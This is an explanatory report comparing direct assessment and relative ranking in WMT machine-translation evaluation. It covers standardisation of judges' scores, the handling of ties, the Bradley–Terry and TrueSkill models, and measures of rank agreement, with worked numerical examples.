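# Direct assessment and relative ranking: do the two kinds of human evaluation rank systems differently?

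## What are direct assessment and relative ranking?

Direct assessment (DA) and relative ranking (RR) are two ways for people to judge the outputs of competing systems. In DA, a judge gives a single output a score from 0 to 100. In RR, a judge puts several outputs for the same input in order. The organisers use either kind of judgment to rank the systems from best to worst, and the people who built the systems care whether the two rankings agree. Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, particularly from WMT, a yearly conference (a workshop before 2016) that has run a public contest between translation systems since 2006. In this report, a system is any program, model or human translator whose outputs people judge. A segment is one test item, usually a sentence or a paragraph, that every system has to translate.

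Take the German sentence *Der letzte Bus fährt heute nicht*. A professional translator has supplied a reference translation, "The last bus is not running today." Three invented systems have a go at it, and a DA judge and an RR judge might respond like this:

| System | Output | DA score | RR rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The last bus isn't running today. | 97 | 1 |
| B | The last bus drives today not. | 60 | 2 |
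| C | The last bus is running today. | 15 | 3 |

The DA judge sees A's output on its own screen, next to the reference, and scores it with a slider. The outputs of B and C appear later among unrelated sentences, or go to other judges, so each output gets a separate score. The RR judge sees all three outputs on one screen and ranks them, and the organisers extract three pairwise judgments from the ranking (A is better than B, A is better than C, and B is better than C). Those judgments would be the same if C were only slightly worse than B. The DA scores show that C, which is fluent but would mislead a bus passenger, is much worse. But they also depend on what a score such as 60 means to the judge who gave it, which isn't a problem in RR.

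### How WMT ran direct assessment

WMT based its version of DA on the design by Graham, Baldwin and colleagues in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* The reference appears in grey at the top of the screen, with the system's output in black below it. The judge uses a slider to rate how far "the black text adequately expresses the meaning of the gray text". The slider has marks at the quarter points but no numbers, and judges cannot change a score once they have submitted it. Graham and colleagues showed each output separately because they expected a translation to score lower if it shared a screen with a very good one.

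Judges in this design do not need to know the source language, so WMT could hire them cheaply through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some of these workers click at random. Graham and colleagues therefore built checks into every batch of 100 items, which contained 70 genuine outputs, 10 reference translations, 10 exact repeats and 10 deliberately damaged copies of outputs from the same batch, with at least 40 items between an output and its matching item. For the 2016 contest, the organisers made the damaged copies by replacing a run of words with a random phrase from elsewhere in the reference document (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*). A worker who reads the items should score the damaged copy lower than the original. The organisers checked this for each worker with a Wilcoxon signed-rank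 test, which tests whether one set of paired scores is consistently lower than the other, and discarded all the work of anyone whose p-value was above 0.05. Of 1,307 workers who judged adequacy, 735 passed. Discarding the rest left 168,000 of 341,520 assessments, slightly under half.

Careful judges still use the scale differently, so the organisers standardise. From each score x they subtract the judge's own mean μ and divide by the judge's own standard deviation σ:

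z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose a harsh judge, whose scores have a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20, gives an output 75. A lenient judge, whose scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, gives the same output 85. Both scores become 1.5 when standardised. A system's final score is the average of its outputs' standardised scores, and these averages determine the ranking of the systems.

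Standardising assumes that every judge saw about the same mix of systems. A judge who happened to get mostly bad translations would have a low mean without being harsh, and standardising would raise those translations' scores. Graham and colleagues keep this risk small by filling each batch with roughly equal numbers of outputs from every system.

### How WMT ran relative ranking

In 2016, direct assessment was a trial, and relative ranking still supplied the official result. The judges for relative ranking were researchers from 33 groups, using 150 accounts. Each screen showed the source segment, the reference and up to five anonymised outputs in random order. The judge ranked the outputs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with ties allowed.

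Five outputs make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, so one screen yields ten pairwise judgments. The slides of WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016) give an example in which a judge ranks five outputs in the order C, A, B, D, E. C then counts as better than four others, A as better than three, B as better than two and D as better than one. The pairwise judgments don't record the size of the gaps, so a system ranked 1 gets the same credit for beating a system ranked 5 as for beating one ranked 2. The ten judgments are also not independent, because a judge who has put C above A and A above B must also put C above B.

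Translation systems often produce identical output. The organisers showed such an output once and then copied its rank to every system that had produced it. Bojar and colleagues report that this increased the number of pairwise judgments from 32,499 screens from an expected 324,990 to 569,287.

Most contests have more than five systems, so no single screen shows them all, and the full ranking has to be built from overlapping groups of five. To do this, WMT used TrueSkill, a statistical model that estimates a hidden strength for each system from the pairwise judgments. The Bradley–Terry model is another such model.

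### Two choices inside each method

DA and RR differ in both how outputs are presented and what the judge is asked to give. In DA, the judge sees each output in isolation and scores it, while in RR the judge sees several side by side and ranks them. An organiser can also combine side-by-side presentation with scoring. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) cites two methods from 2018, RankME and EASL, in which the judge sees several outputs together and scores each of them. The paper's own method, cESA, does the same. It builds on Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which the judge marks the errors in a single output before scoring it, but shows several outputs on the screen.

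| | The judge gives a score | The judge gives an order |
|---|---|---|
| **Isolated presentation** | DA, ESA | – |
| **Side-by-side presentation** | cESA, RankME, EASL | RR |

One cell is empty because a judge cannot rank outputs without seeing them together. An analyst can still compute a ranking from separate scores afterwards. Bojar, Graham and Kamran (2017), in *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*, did this for language pairs with too few DA scores per segment. They recorded the higher-scored of two translations of the same sentence as better if the scores were more than 25 points apart, and ignored the closer pairs. For English to Czech, they kept 32,810 of 67,404 translation pairs. The result looks like RR data, but the judges never compared two outputs.

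DA and RR differ in whether the judge sees an output alone or beside others, and in whether the judge gives a score or a ranking. Either difference could make the two methods disagree, and an experiment with only these two methods cannot separate them. In the 2016 contest, the methods could also have disagreed because the RR judges were researchers who saw the source sentence, while the DA judges were crowd workers who had only the reference to compare with the output. Side-by-side scoring has judges score outputs shown together, so it shares one feature with each method and is the natural way to find out which feature matters.

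### Why WMT kept changing its official method

WMT started with scores in 2006 and 2007, when judges rated outputs from 1 to 5 for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and for fluency (whether the text reads naturally). The judging form in Koehn's *Evaluating Evaluation* (2007) lists five systems with both scales beside each, which suggests that judges already scored several outputs at a time. The organisers found the scores slow to collect and unreliable. *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) reports that a judge needed 26 seconds per sentence, and that two judges gave the same sentence the same score less than 40% of the time. That corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.225 to 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

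Vilar, Leusch and colleagues (2007) argued for comparison in *Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Through Binary System Comparisons*. They said that it is very hard to define precisely what a 3 or a 4 means, and that judges struggle to pick a number even with guidelines. The same judges can normally say which of two translations of a sentence is better. Since the aim is usually to rank systems, losing the absolute scores matters little. A trial at WMT in 2007 also favoured ranking. Graham and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.37 for ranking whole sentences and 0.31 for adequacy scores, though Callison-Burch and colleagues give a lower figure for the scores.

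Ranking was the official method from 2008 to 2016. Its better agreement did not last, and by 2013 the average kappa had fallen to 0.26, about the same as for the discredited five-point scores. Graham and colleagues also objected that a ranking doesn't record how much better one translation is than another.

WMT switched to DA in 2017, and the deciding factor seems to have been labour. Graham (2016), in the conference slides *Direct Assessment*, gives the reasons for considering DA alone the following year. The two methods' results were highly correlated in the trial, with coefficients from 0.920 to 0.997. RR took about 8 hours of judging per system, while DA might need about 2.5. For translation into English, crowd workers could do all the judging, which would spare the researchers who had been doing the ranking. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the 2018 Conference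 on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, defended the choice on the same ground, as a good trade-off between effort and reliable distinctions.

Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, report that several studies found crowd workers worse than professional translators at noticing subtle errors, and that WMT came to prefer professionals. From 2022 the organisers also described the points on the DA scale more fully. The scores remained noisy. On English to German in 2023, DA placed the human translation in the second group of systems, while a more laborious method put it alone at the top.

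That method was Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Trained experts mark every error in an output and label its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, give the usual version:

MQM score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

An output with two major errors and one minor error scores −11. If the segment contained the same passage twice, translated the same way, the score would fall to −22 although the translation was no worse, so the formula is awkward for texts of varying length. Cost is a bigger obstacle. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM segment can cost up to ten times as much as a DA segment, and for some languages there are no trained experts to hire. Since 2021, WMT has used MQM mainly to test automatic metrics, with the human scores as the standard.

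ESA was a compromise between the two. The judge marks the problem spans in an output as major or minor, without naming a type, and then gives a score from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. Because the judge sets the score instead of a formula, an output isn't marked down for being long. Bilingual speakers or ordinary translators can do the work. Kocmi and colleagues tried ESA on 13 systems. It ranked 74 of the 78 pairs of systems (94.9%) in the same order as WMT's own MQM results, and a fresh round of MQM with new annotators had the same rate of agreement. WMT adopted ESA in 2024. In 2025, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), professional annotators used it for all but two of the language pairs with human evaluation, and the other two used MQM.

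WMT (2026) announced contrastive human evaluation as one of the year's largest changes, and the instructions for a related WMT task call the method contrastive ESA. After nine years of isolated scoring, WMT is again showing judges translations side by side, but now keeps the scores. Zouhar and colleagues argue that scoring in isolation is noisy and expensive. When outputs appear together, a mistake spotted in one translation helps the judge spot the same mistake in the next, and the judge reads the source only once for several outputs. In their trial, showing three at a time cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. Judges may also return to earlier screens and revise, which the original DA design forbade.

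### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Studies that compare the two methods usually report one of two coefficients, and they can give very different impressions of the same data. Here are four invented systems with an average standardised score from DA and an inferred strength from RR:

| System | DA | RR |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| L | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| M | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| N | −0.75 | −0.75 |

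Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order (the discordant pairs). It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Four systems make six pairs. Both methods rank K, L and M above N, so three pairs are in the same order. The other three pairs (K and L, K and M, and L and M) are discordant, so tau is 3/6 − 3/6 = 0.

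The Pearson correlation, r, looks at the values themselves and measures how close they come to lying on a rising straight line when one set is plotted against the other. With x for the DA values, y for the RR values, and x̄ and ȳ for their means:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Both means are 0 here, so the numerator is 0.06 + 0.0625 + 0.06 + 0.5625 = 0.745. The two sums under the root are 0.755 each, so r is 0.745 / 0.755, or about 0.987. The top three systems are in reversed order, with K first under DA and M first under RR, even though most readers would take an r this high as proof that the methods agree.

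The correlation is high because of system N. Both methods place N so far below the others that it contributes three quarters of the sum in the numerator. Without N, r drops from 0.987 to −1. Real contests can also have one system far below the rest. In the official 2016 results for Czech to English, eleven systems scored between 0.62 and −0.07 and the twelfth scored −1.48. A high Pearson correlation in such a contest may mean little more than that both methods give a very bad system a low score.

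Tau gives a swap of K and L, whose DA scores differ by only 0.05, the same weight as a swap of K and N. A low tau among near-equal systems may therefore reflect only chance variation in a few people's judgments.

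## How much does the order depend on the formula that combines the judgments?

Two rankings can differ even when they come from the same judgments. When WMT used relative ranking, it collected thousands of pairwise judgments for each language pair, and there are several reasonable ways to combine these into one list. Averaging DA scores involves similar choices. If two formulas rank the systems differently from the same RR data, then a few swaps between an RR ranking and a DA ranking are weak evidence that people judge differently under the two methods.

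### Ties

The simplest formula is the win ratio, the share of its pairwise judgments that a system wins. The awkward part is ties. If W, T and L are a system's wins, ties and losses, an organiser can choose between:

- counting ties as wins: (W + T) / (W + T + L)
- counting ties as losses: W / (W + T + L)
- ignoring ties: W / (W + L)

WMT's official ranking counted ties as wins until 2011. That year, *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) re-examined the English-to-Czech results from 2010. The table shows six of the 17 systems, with scores in per cent. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

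| System | Ties as wins | Ties as losses | Ties ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-B | 70.4 | 49.1 | 62.4 |
| CU-Bojar | 65.6 | 45.0 | 56.7 |
| UEdin | 62.2 | 39.6 | 51.2 |
| PC-Trans | 62.1 | 49.4 | 56.6 |
| CU-Tecto | 60.1 | 44.1 | 52.5 |
| Eurotrans | 54.0 | 39.3 | 46.1 |

With the same judgments, PC-Trans ranks fourth of the six systems if ties count as wins and first if they count as losses. The two rankings order 4 of the 15 pairs of systems differently, which gives a Kendall's tau of only 0.47.

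PC-Trans, a commercial product that its makers had tuned by hand using resources very different from the other entrants', tied in 12.7% of its comparisons. CU-Bojar, which used the translation toolkit Moses, as other entrants did, tied in about 20.6%. Systems with the same toolkit tend to produce similar translations, and judges often call similar translations equal. Counting ties as wins therefore favors systems that resemble their competitors.

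Hopkins and May (2013), in *Models of Translation Competitions*, give an extreme case. Systems A and B are equally good: A wins a third of their comparisons, B wins a third, and a third are ties. If ties count as wins, both score 2/3. If someone then enters B a second time under the name C, B always ties with its copy, so its average over the two opponents rises to (2/3 + 1) / 2 = 5/6, while A stays at 2/3.

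Bojar and colleagues recommended ignoring ties, which puts CU-Bojar and PC-Trans nearly level, and WMT followed the recommendation in 2012. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, objected that if judges nearly always call two systems equal, that ought to affect the ranking. When ties are ignored, two systems that tie 97 times in 100 and split the other three comparisons 2–1 get the same head-to-head ratio as two systems that never tie and split 300 comparisons 200–100.

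### Luck in opponents

Each RR screen showed a random selection of outputs, so some systems faced stronger competition than others. Before 2012, the organisers included the reference translation among the outputs to check the judges. It was the hardest to beat, winning or tying about 96% of its comparisons, so a system that often appeared on the same screen was likely to lose more often.

That argument is sound, but the damage is hard to find in the data. Bojar and colleagues correlated each system's score with the share of its screens that included the reference. The correlation was −0.43 for English to German, as they feared, but +0.34 for Spanish to English. Across all the language pairs it was −0.11, close to zero.

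They also found pairs of systems whose official order contradicted their head-to-head results. CU-Tecto and CU-Bojar appeared together on 81 screens, where CU-Tecto won 37 times, lost 29 and tied 15. Yet CU-Bojar ranks higher in all three columns of the table. Perhaps CU-Tecto was unlucky in its comparisons with other systems, or perhaps 81 comparisons are too few to be reliable.

To find out, Bojar and colleagues had six people compare the two systems blind on the 63 sentences from those screens. Two of the six were the systems' main authors, and each slightly preferred their own system. Three people favoured CU-Bojar and three favoured CU-Tecto, with 125 individual judgments to 118. All six gave the same answer for only 24% of the sentences. A better formula can't do much to rank a pair like this, because the judges don't agree on which system is better.

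### The order that contradicts the fewest judgments

Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, thought the win ratio could not be fixed. Two systems' ratios come from different sentences, opponents and judges, so comparing them is suspect however one counts ties. Lopez wanted to order two systems using only the judgments that compared them directly with each other.

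One way to rank systems is to put first the one that beats all the others, then repeat with the rest. This fails if the results form a loop. Suppose E beats F by 6 judgments, F beats G by 4, and G beats E by 1. Every possible order contradicts at least one result. The order E, F, G overrules only G's win over E, a margin of 1. F, G, E would overrule a margin of 6, and G, E, F a margin of 4. Lopez chooses the order that overrules the smallest total margin. Finding that order is called the minimum feedback arc set problem. It can be intractable for large contests, but WMT's contests had few loops, and a program solved all 25 that Lopez tried in a few minutes.

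Those 25 contests came from 2010 and 2011, and 16 of them contained loops. In the worst case, French to English in 2010, even the best order of the 24 systems conflicted with the judgments by a total margin of 61. Over all 25 contests, that total was 396 for Lopez's orders, 979 for the ratio that ignores ties, and 1,140 for the official formula.

For English to Czech in 2011, the system CU-Marecek beat every other system head to head but ranked third under the official formula. In an Urdu-to-English contest with eight systems, the official ranking correlated only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.19) with the ranking that counted ties as losses and left out the reference.

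The totals are weaker evidence for Lopez's method than they seem. The method minimises the number of overruled judgments, so it was bound to do best on that measure, whether or not its orders are closer to the truth. A win by one judgment can also decide a system's place in the ranking. When Hopkins and May reanalysed the 2011 English-to-Czech data, they found CU-Marecek and the two systems officially ranked above it so close that any order of the three was essentially arbitrary.

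Using only direct comparisons also ignores evidence. Suppose X and Y have split their comparisons evenly, but X loses to Z 90% of the time and Y loses to Z only 55% of the time. Y is probably the better system. Lopez's method scores the orders Z, X, Y and Z, Y, X equally, because neither contradicts the majority result for any pair.

### Bradley–Terry

A strength model can use that indirect evidence. In the Bradley–Terry model, each system i has a hidden strength s_i, and the probability that it beats system j depends on the two strengths:

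P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

Two systems of equal strength each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one is stronger by 1, its probability rises to 0.73, and if it is stronger by 2, to 0.88. These probabilities depend only on the difference in strength, so the analyst can set any one system's strength to 0. This form of the model doesn't allow for ties, so the analyst has to drop them or extend the model.

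The analyst then looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. At that point, every system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If n_ij is the number of times i met j, and W_i is the number of comparisons that i won, then for every system i:

W_i = Σ_j n_ij × P(i beats j)

A system with hard opponents therefore needs fewer wins to reach a given strength. Here is an invented contest between three systems that met each other unequally often:

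| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 300 | P wins 240, Q wins 60 |
| Q and R | 100 | Q wins 60, R wins 40 |
| P and R | 14 | P wins 12, R wins 2 |

P wins 252 of its 314 comparisons (80%), Q wins 120 of 400 (30%) and R wins 42 of 114 (37%). The win ratio therefore gives the order P, R, Q, even though Q beats R 60–40 and does better than R against P. Q's ratio is low because three quarters of its comparisons are against P, the best system, while R is rarely compared with P.

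With R's strength set to 0, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives Q a strength of 0.405 and P a strength of 1.792, so the exponentials for R, Q and P are 1, 1.5 and 6. P should then beat Q with probability 6 / 7.5 = 0.8, Q should beat R with probability 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6, and P should beat R with probability 6 / 7 = 0.857. These are exactly the proportions in the table, so no other strengths could fit better. The order is P, Q, R.

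By 2013 WMT was using a simpler repair called Expected Wins. It averages a system's win rates against each opponent, so every opponent counts equally however often the two systems met. Q gets (20% + 60%) / 2 = 40% and R gets (40% + 14%) / 2 = 27%, which also puts Q ahead. The weakness is that R's 14 comparisons with P now count as much as its 100 with Q.

If every pair of systems is compared equally often and there are no ties, Bradley–Terry and the win ratio always give the same order, because a stronger system then has more expected wins. WMT picked the systems for each screen at random, so some pairs were compared somewhat more often than others, but the imbalance was much smaller than in this example.

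The curve that turns strengths into probabilities is an assumption. *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons* (2025) describes a way to estimate both the curve and the strengths from the results. This made predictions more accurate for men's professional tennis matches.

### TrueSkill

TrueSkill, the model behind WMT's official RR results in 2016, is a relative of Bradley–Terry that Microsoft used to match players in online Xbox games. It has two numbers for each system: μ, the current estimate of the system's strength, and σ, the uncertainty of that estimate. Both change after every judgment. Sakaguchi and colleagues, who adapted TrueSkill for WMT, set out the calculation. When system 1 beats system 2, it goes as follows:

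1. Take the difference between the estimates, t = μ₁ − μ₂.
2. Combine the sources of uncertainty into c, where c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂². The constant β stands for the randomness of a single result.
3. Compute x = (t − ε) / c, where ε is the margin within which a judge would call a tie.
4. Compute the surprise, v = φ(x) / Φ(x), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The less likely the result was, the larger v is.
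5. Raise μ₁ by σ₁²v / c and lower μ₂ by σ₂²v / c.
6. Multiply each σ² by 1 − (σ² / c²) × v(v + x), which makes both estimates more certain.

Suppose a judge compares two new systems, X and Y, and prefers X. Sakaguchi and colleagues started every system at μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, with ε = 0.25. Setting β to 0.5 simplifies the arithmetic by making c exactly 1. Then x = −0.25 and v = 0.387 / 0.401 = 0.964, so X's μ rises by 0.25 × 0.964 to 0.241, and Y's falls to −0.241. Each σ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.455.

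On the next sentence, the judge prefers Y. This is an upset, so v is now 1.34 and each estimate moves by 0.290, which puts Y at 0.049 and X at −0.049. If X had won again, each estimate would have moved by only 0.141.

The two systems have one win each, but Y is ahead because its win came later. This makes sense for gamers, who improve with practice, so their recent results are better evidence of their current skill. A translation system's outputs don't change during the evaluation, so Sakaguchi and colleagues made β grow with the number of judgments. This makes every step small and reduces the effect of the order in which the judgments arrive. TrueSkill also has a separate version of v for ties, which pulls the two estimates together. The organisers can therefore use ties as evidence that two systems are close, instead of discarding them or counting them as wins.

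### How much the choice of model matters

By 2012 there were so many formulas that the organisers published five rankings of the English-to-German systems without saying which one to trust. Hopkins and May complained about this and proposed choosing between models by fitting each one to some of the judgments and testing how well it predicted the rest.

Sakaguchi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ten language pairs from WMT 2013. They compared Expected Wins, TrueSkill and a model by Hopkins and May in which the quality of each system's translations follows a normal distribution. For each pair of systems, the model had to predict whether a judge would prefer the first, prefer the second or call a tie. The test set was 2,000 judgments by researchers. After training on other researchers' judgments, the models had these accuracies:

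| Training judgments | Expected Wins | Normal-distribution model | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 46.0% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| 1,600 | 48.1% | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| 6,400 | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

The models do not use the sentences themselves, so they must make the same prediction every time the same two systems are compared. The highest accuracy any such model could reach was 52.5%. TrueSkill leads by about two points with 400 judgments and by almost nothing with 6,400. Some of the lead at 400 judgments may not come from the formula, because TrueSkill was trained on comparisons it selected, while the other two models were trained on random ones.

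The same experiments addressed another concern about RR, that the ten pairwise judgments from one screen are not independent. TrueSkill can model a screen as one match between five players or as ten separate two-player matches. With 6,400 pairwise judgments, its accuracy was 49.5% either way.

In 2014, WMT ran its own test of the three models on unseen judgments. TrueSkill performed best and became the official method, according to *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016).

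Nearly equal accuracies don't guarantee the same order, but the orders are very close in the one case where Sakaguchi and colleagues give full lists. WMT's official 2013 ranking for French to English used Expected Wins. TrueSkill's ranking of the same 13 systems differs from it in 2 of the 78 pairs, for a tau of 0.95. Both swaps are between neighbours that WMT had placed in the same cluster, meaning it regarded them as tied. TrueSkill's ranking also used only 25,000 of the roughly 80,000 judgments, so the change of formula may not have caused both swaps.

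This gives a rough baseline for comparing RR with DA. With plenty of judgments, a fair draw and a sensible treatment of ties, changing the formula may swap a few neighbouring systems of nearly equal strength. If RR and DA disagree by no more than that, we don't need to look for an explanation in how people judge. The older win ratios could distort the order much more, so RR rankings from before 2012 are a poor standard for judging another method.

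### Standardised scores depend on the company too

Although judges rate each output on its own, standardising their ratings makes a system's score depend on the other outputs the same judges rated. When judges get different mixes of outputs, a system can therefore be lucky or unlucky in its opponents, as in relative ranking.

Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, uses batches of four scores to show how an output's standardised score depends on the rest of its batch. An output with a raw score of 50 gets a standardised score of 0 in a batch of 25, 50, 50 and 75, 0.39 in a batch of 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in a batch of 25, 50, 75 and 100. These differences could reflect real differences in quality if one judge is harsher than another, or they could come entirely from the other outputs in the batch. An analyst can't tell which from the scores alone.

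The order of two systems can flip as a result. Suppose two equally strict judges score different batches. One gives system S a 60 in a strong batch with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 15, so S's standardized score is −1. The other gives system T a 55 in a weak batch with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20, so T's standardized score is 0.5. S had the higher raw score but now ranks well below T. Using raw scores would fix this case, but then a system could gain from having lenient judges.

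The original DA design kept this risk small by mixing single sentences from all the systems in each batch. In 2019 WMT began to show judges whole documents, each translated by one system, with the sentences in order. There were often ten or more systems and more than ten sentences per document, so a batch of 100 items could no longer cover every system. For English to Lithuanian that year, the system Online-X appeared in 38 batches, and only 17 of these also contained output from Online-A. For many language pairs, the data identified the batch but not the judge, so WMT standardised each batch separately, even if one person had judged several.

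Knowles recalculated 46 WMT rankings from 2018 to 2020 to see how much this mattered. In each one, she deleted the judgments of some outputs before standardising. If standardising corrected only for the judges' habits, the remaining systems should have stayed in the same order. The table gives the number of rankings in which the order changed.

| Outputs deleted | Single sentences | Whole documents |
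|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| The lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| The highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Many of these changes were small, since a single swap between close neighbours counted as a change. But deleting the human translations also changed the clusters in 12 of the 25 document rankings, compared with 1 of the 21 sentence rankings.

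Deleting outputs leaves less data, which might itself make a ranking unstable. Knowles therefore ran another simulation that kept every output but divided the raw scores of the human translations by a number from 1.25 to 10, as if a worse system had replaced them. The document rankings were again the less stable ones.

The order changed unusually sharply for English to German in 2020, which had about 1,124 judgments per system. In the original ranking, the system AFRL was slightly ahead of PROMT_NMT, in the same cluster. When the scores of the human translations were divided by 1.25 or 1.5, AFRL ranked significantly higher, but when they were divided by 2, PROMT_NMT did. Dividing by 4 or 10 put the two systems back in one cluster, with PROMT_NMT ahead. The raw scores of AFRL and PROMT_NMT were left unchanged in every case.

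A system's rank can also depend on which documents it is scored on. In the English-to-Lithuanian data, Knowles found some documents that nearly every system translated well and others that nearly every system translated poorly. Judges did not score every system on every document, so one of two close systems could be scored on harder documents. Her simplest suggestion is to score all the systems on the same documents. She also suggests that every judge could score one shared set of outputs, and that the mean and standard deviation of a judge's scores on that set could be used to standardise the rest of that judge's scores. This would distinguish a harsh judge from one who was given poor translations, provided that each judge stays equally harsh from one batch to the next.

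WMT tested direct assessment alongside relative ranking in 2016, before the change to whole documents, so the trial used the design that was much steadier in these simulations.

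## Why could ratings and comparisons disagree even with unlimited data?

If every judge both scored and compared every output, chance and luck in opponents would no longer affect the rankings. The two methods could still rank the systems differently, because an average score and a win rate measure different things, and because people may judge an output differently when they score it than when they compare it with another.

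### Averages and majorities

Suppose judges evaluate systems A and B on ten segments. B scores 2 points higher than A on seven segments and 20 points lower on the other three, perhaps because its wording is usually a little better but it occasionally drops a "not". B gains 14 points and loses 60, so A's average is 4.6 points higher. But a judge who compares the outputs prefers B on seven of the ten segments. DA therefore ranks A first and RR ranks B first, even though the judges hold the same opinion of every output in both methods. Adding more segments with the same mix wouldn't change either ranking.

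A conflict like this is impossible if the score differences are symmetric about their centre. Suppose A leads by 3 points on average. Under symmetry, a difference of −7 is as common as one of +13, because both are 10 points from the centre. Every segment that A loses is therefore matched by one that A wins by a larger margin, so A can't lose more comparisons than it wins. For the methods to conflict, the differences have to be lopsided, with one system winning often by a little and the other winning rarely by a lot.

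Real judges are also noisy, which makes a conflict less likely. A judge often picks the wrong output when the true difference is 2 points, but hardly ever when it is 20. Suppose the difference a judge perceives varies around the true difference with a standard deviation of 5 points. The judge then prefers B only 66% of the time on the seven close segments and almost never on the other three. B's win rate falls from 70% to 46%, and A wins under both methods. More data doesn't restore B's lead, because each new comparison is as noisy as the last.

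Noise of 5 points is small. In the cESA trial by Zouhar and colleagues, professional translators who scored the same translation twice gave scores that differed by 8 to 14 points on average, depending on how many outputs were on the screen. Some of that noise may cancel out when a judge compares two outputs directly. A also benefits if judges call every 2-point difference a tie and the organiser ignores ties, because A then wins all the remaining comparisons. The win rate and the average therefore conflict only if judges reliably notice the small differences, as they might with an awkward phrase that one system keeps using.

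Automatic metrics have no such noise, because a program always gives the same output the same score. *Better than Average* (2021) re-examined 296 evaluations of language-processing systems, which used 18 metrics in total. In about 30% of the evaluations, the choice between the mean, the median and the Bradley–Terry model changed which system came first. Human judges would probably produce fewer conflicts, because even a tiny difference in metric scores counts as a win.

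Using medians instead of means doesn't solve the problem. If A scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on five segments and B scores 11, 21, 31, 41 and 0, B wins four of the five comparisons, but A has the higher median, 30 to 21.

Whether to use the average rating or the win rate depends on what the output is for. The average is the better guide for an agency that pays people to correct every translation, because the costs of fixing large and small errors add up. Someone who needs a single sentence translated and wants the version more likely to be better should go by the win rate.

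### Loops

With three systems, comparisons may not give an order at all. In this invented example, each segment stands for a third of a very large test set:

| System | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| Y | 80 | 90 | 55 | 75 |
| Z | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80 |

X beats Y on segments 1 and 3, Y beats Z on segments 1 and 2, and Z beats X on segments 2 and 3. The results form a loop, in which each system beats one rival on two of the three segments and loses to the other rival on two of the three. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three systems the same strength, since each wins half its comparisons. The averages still give a clear order of Z, Y, X.

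Each judge in this example is consistent and can easily rank all three outputs on one screen. The loop appears only when the organiser combines the rankings from all the screens, which voting theorists call Condorcet's paradox. Some of the loops that Lopez found in the WMT data rested on very small margins and might have vanished with more judgments, but this one would remain.

Similarly, *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that no system beat all the others head to head in a contest between systems that explain the scores of translation metrics. Without exact ties, this guarantees a loop, because moving from each system to one that beats it eventually leads back to a system already visited. These results came from computed scores, so they don't show how often human preferences form loops.

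Averages avoid loops, but they depend on the exact size of the scores. Suppose the judges had given X a 75 on segment 2 instead of a 40. X would still be last on that segment, so every comparison would come out the same. But X's average would rise to 81.7, moving it from last place to first.

### What averaging assumes about people's preferences

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, used economic theory to work out when an average rating reflects what people prefer. They treat a system as a lottery whose prizes are its outputs. A rating estimates the utility of one prize, meaning how good the judge finds that text, and the average rating estimates the expected utility of a ticket. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a person's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility only if they meet four conditions:

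- **Completeness:** for any two systems, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- **Continuity:** if Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Independence:** mixing the same share of a third system into both X and Y doesn't change which of them the person prefers.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think that independence often fails. For example, a company may prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y when neither ever swears. If the same small share of outputs from a chatbot that swears were mixed into both, the company may decide that it can't use either and stop caring which is better. The average ratings would still favour X.

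This objection also applies to comparisons. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that someone may reject a system that wins most of its comparisons if it occasionally fails catastrophically. One person may judge a system by the majority of its outputs and another by its worst output, and no rule for combining judgments of single outputs suits both. Their argument is therefore a reason to doubt rankings from either method, and it doesn't favor RR over DA.

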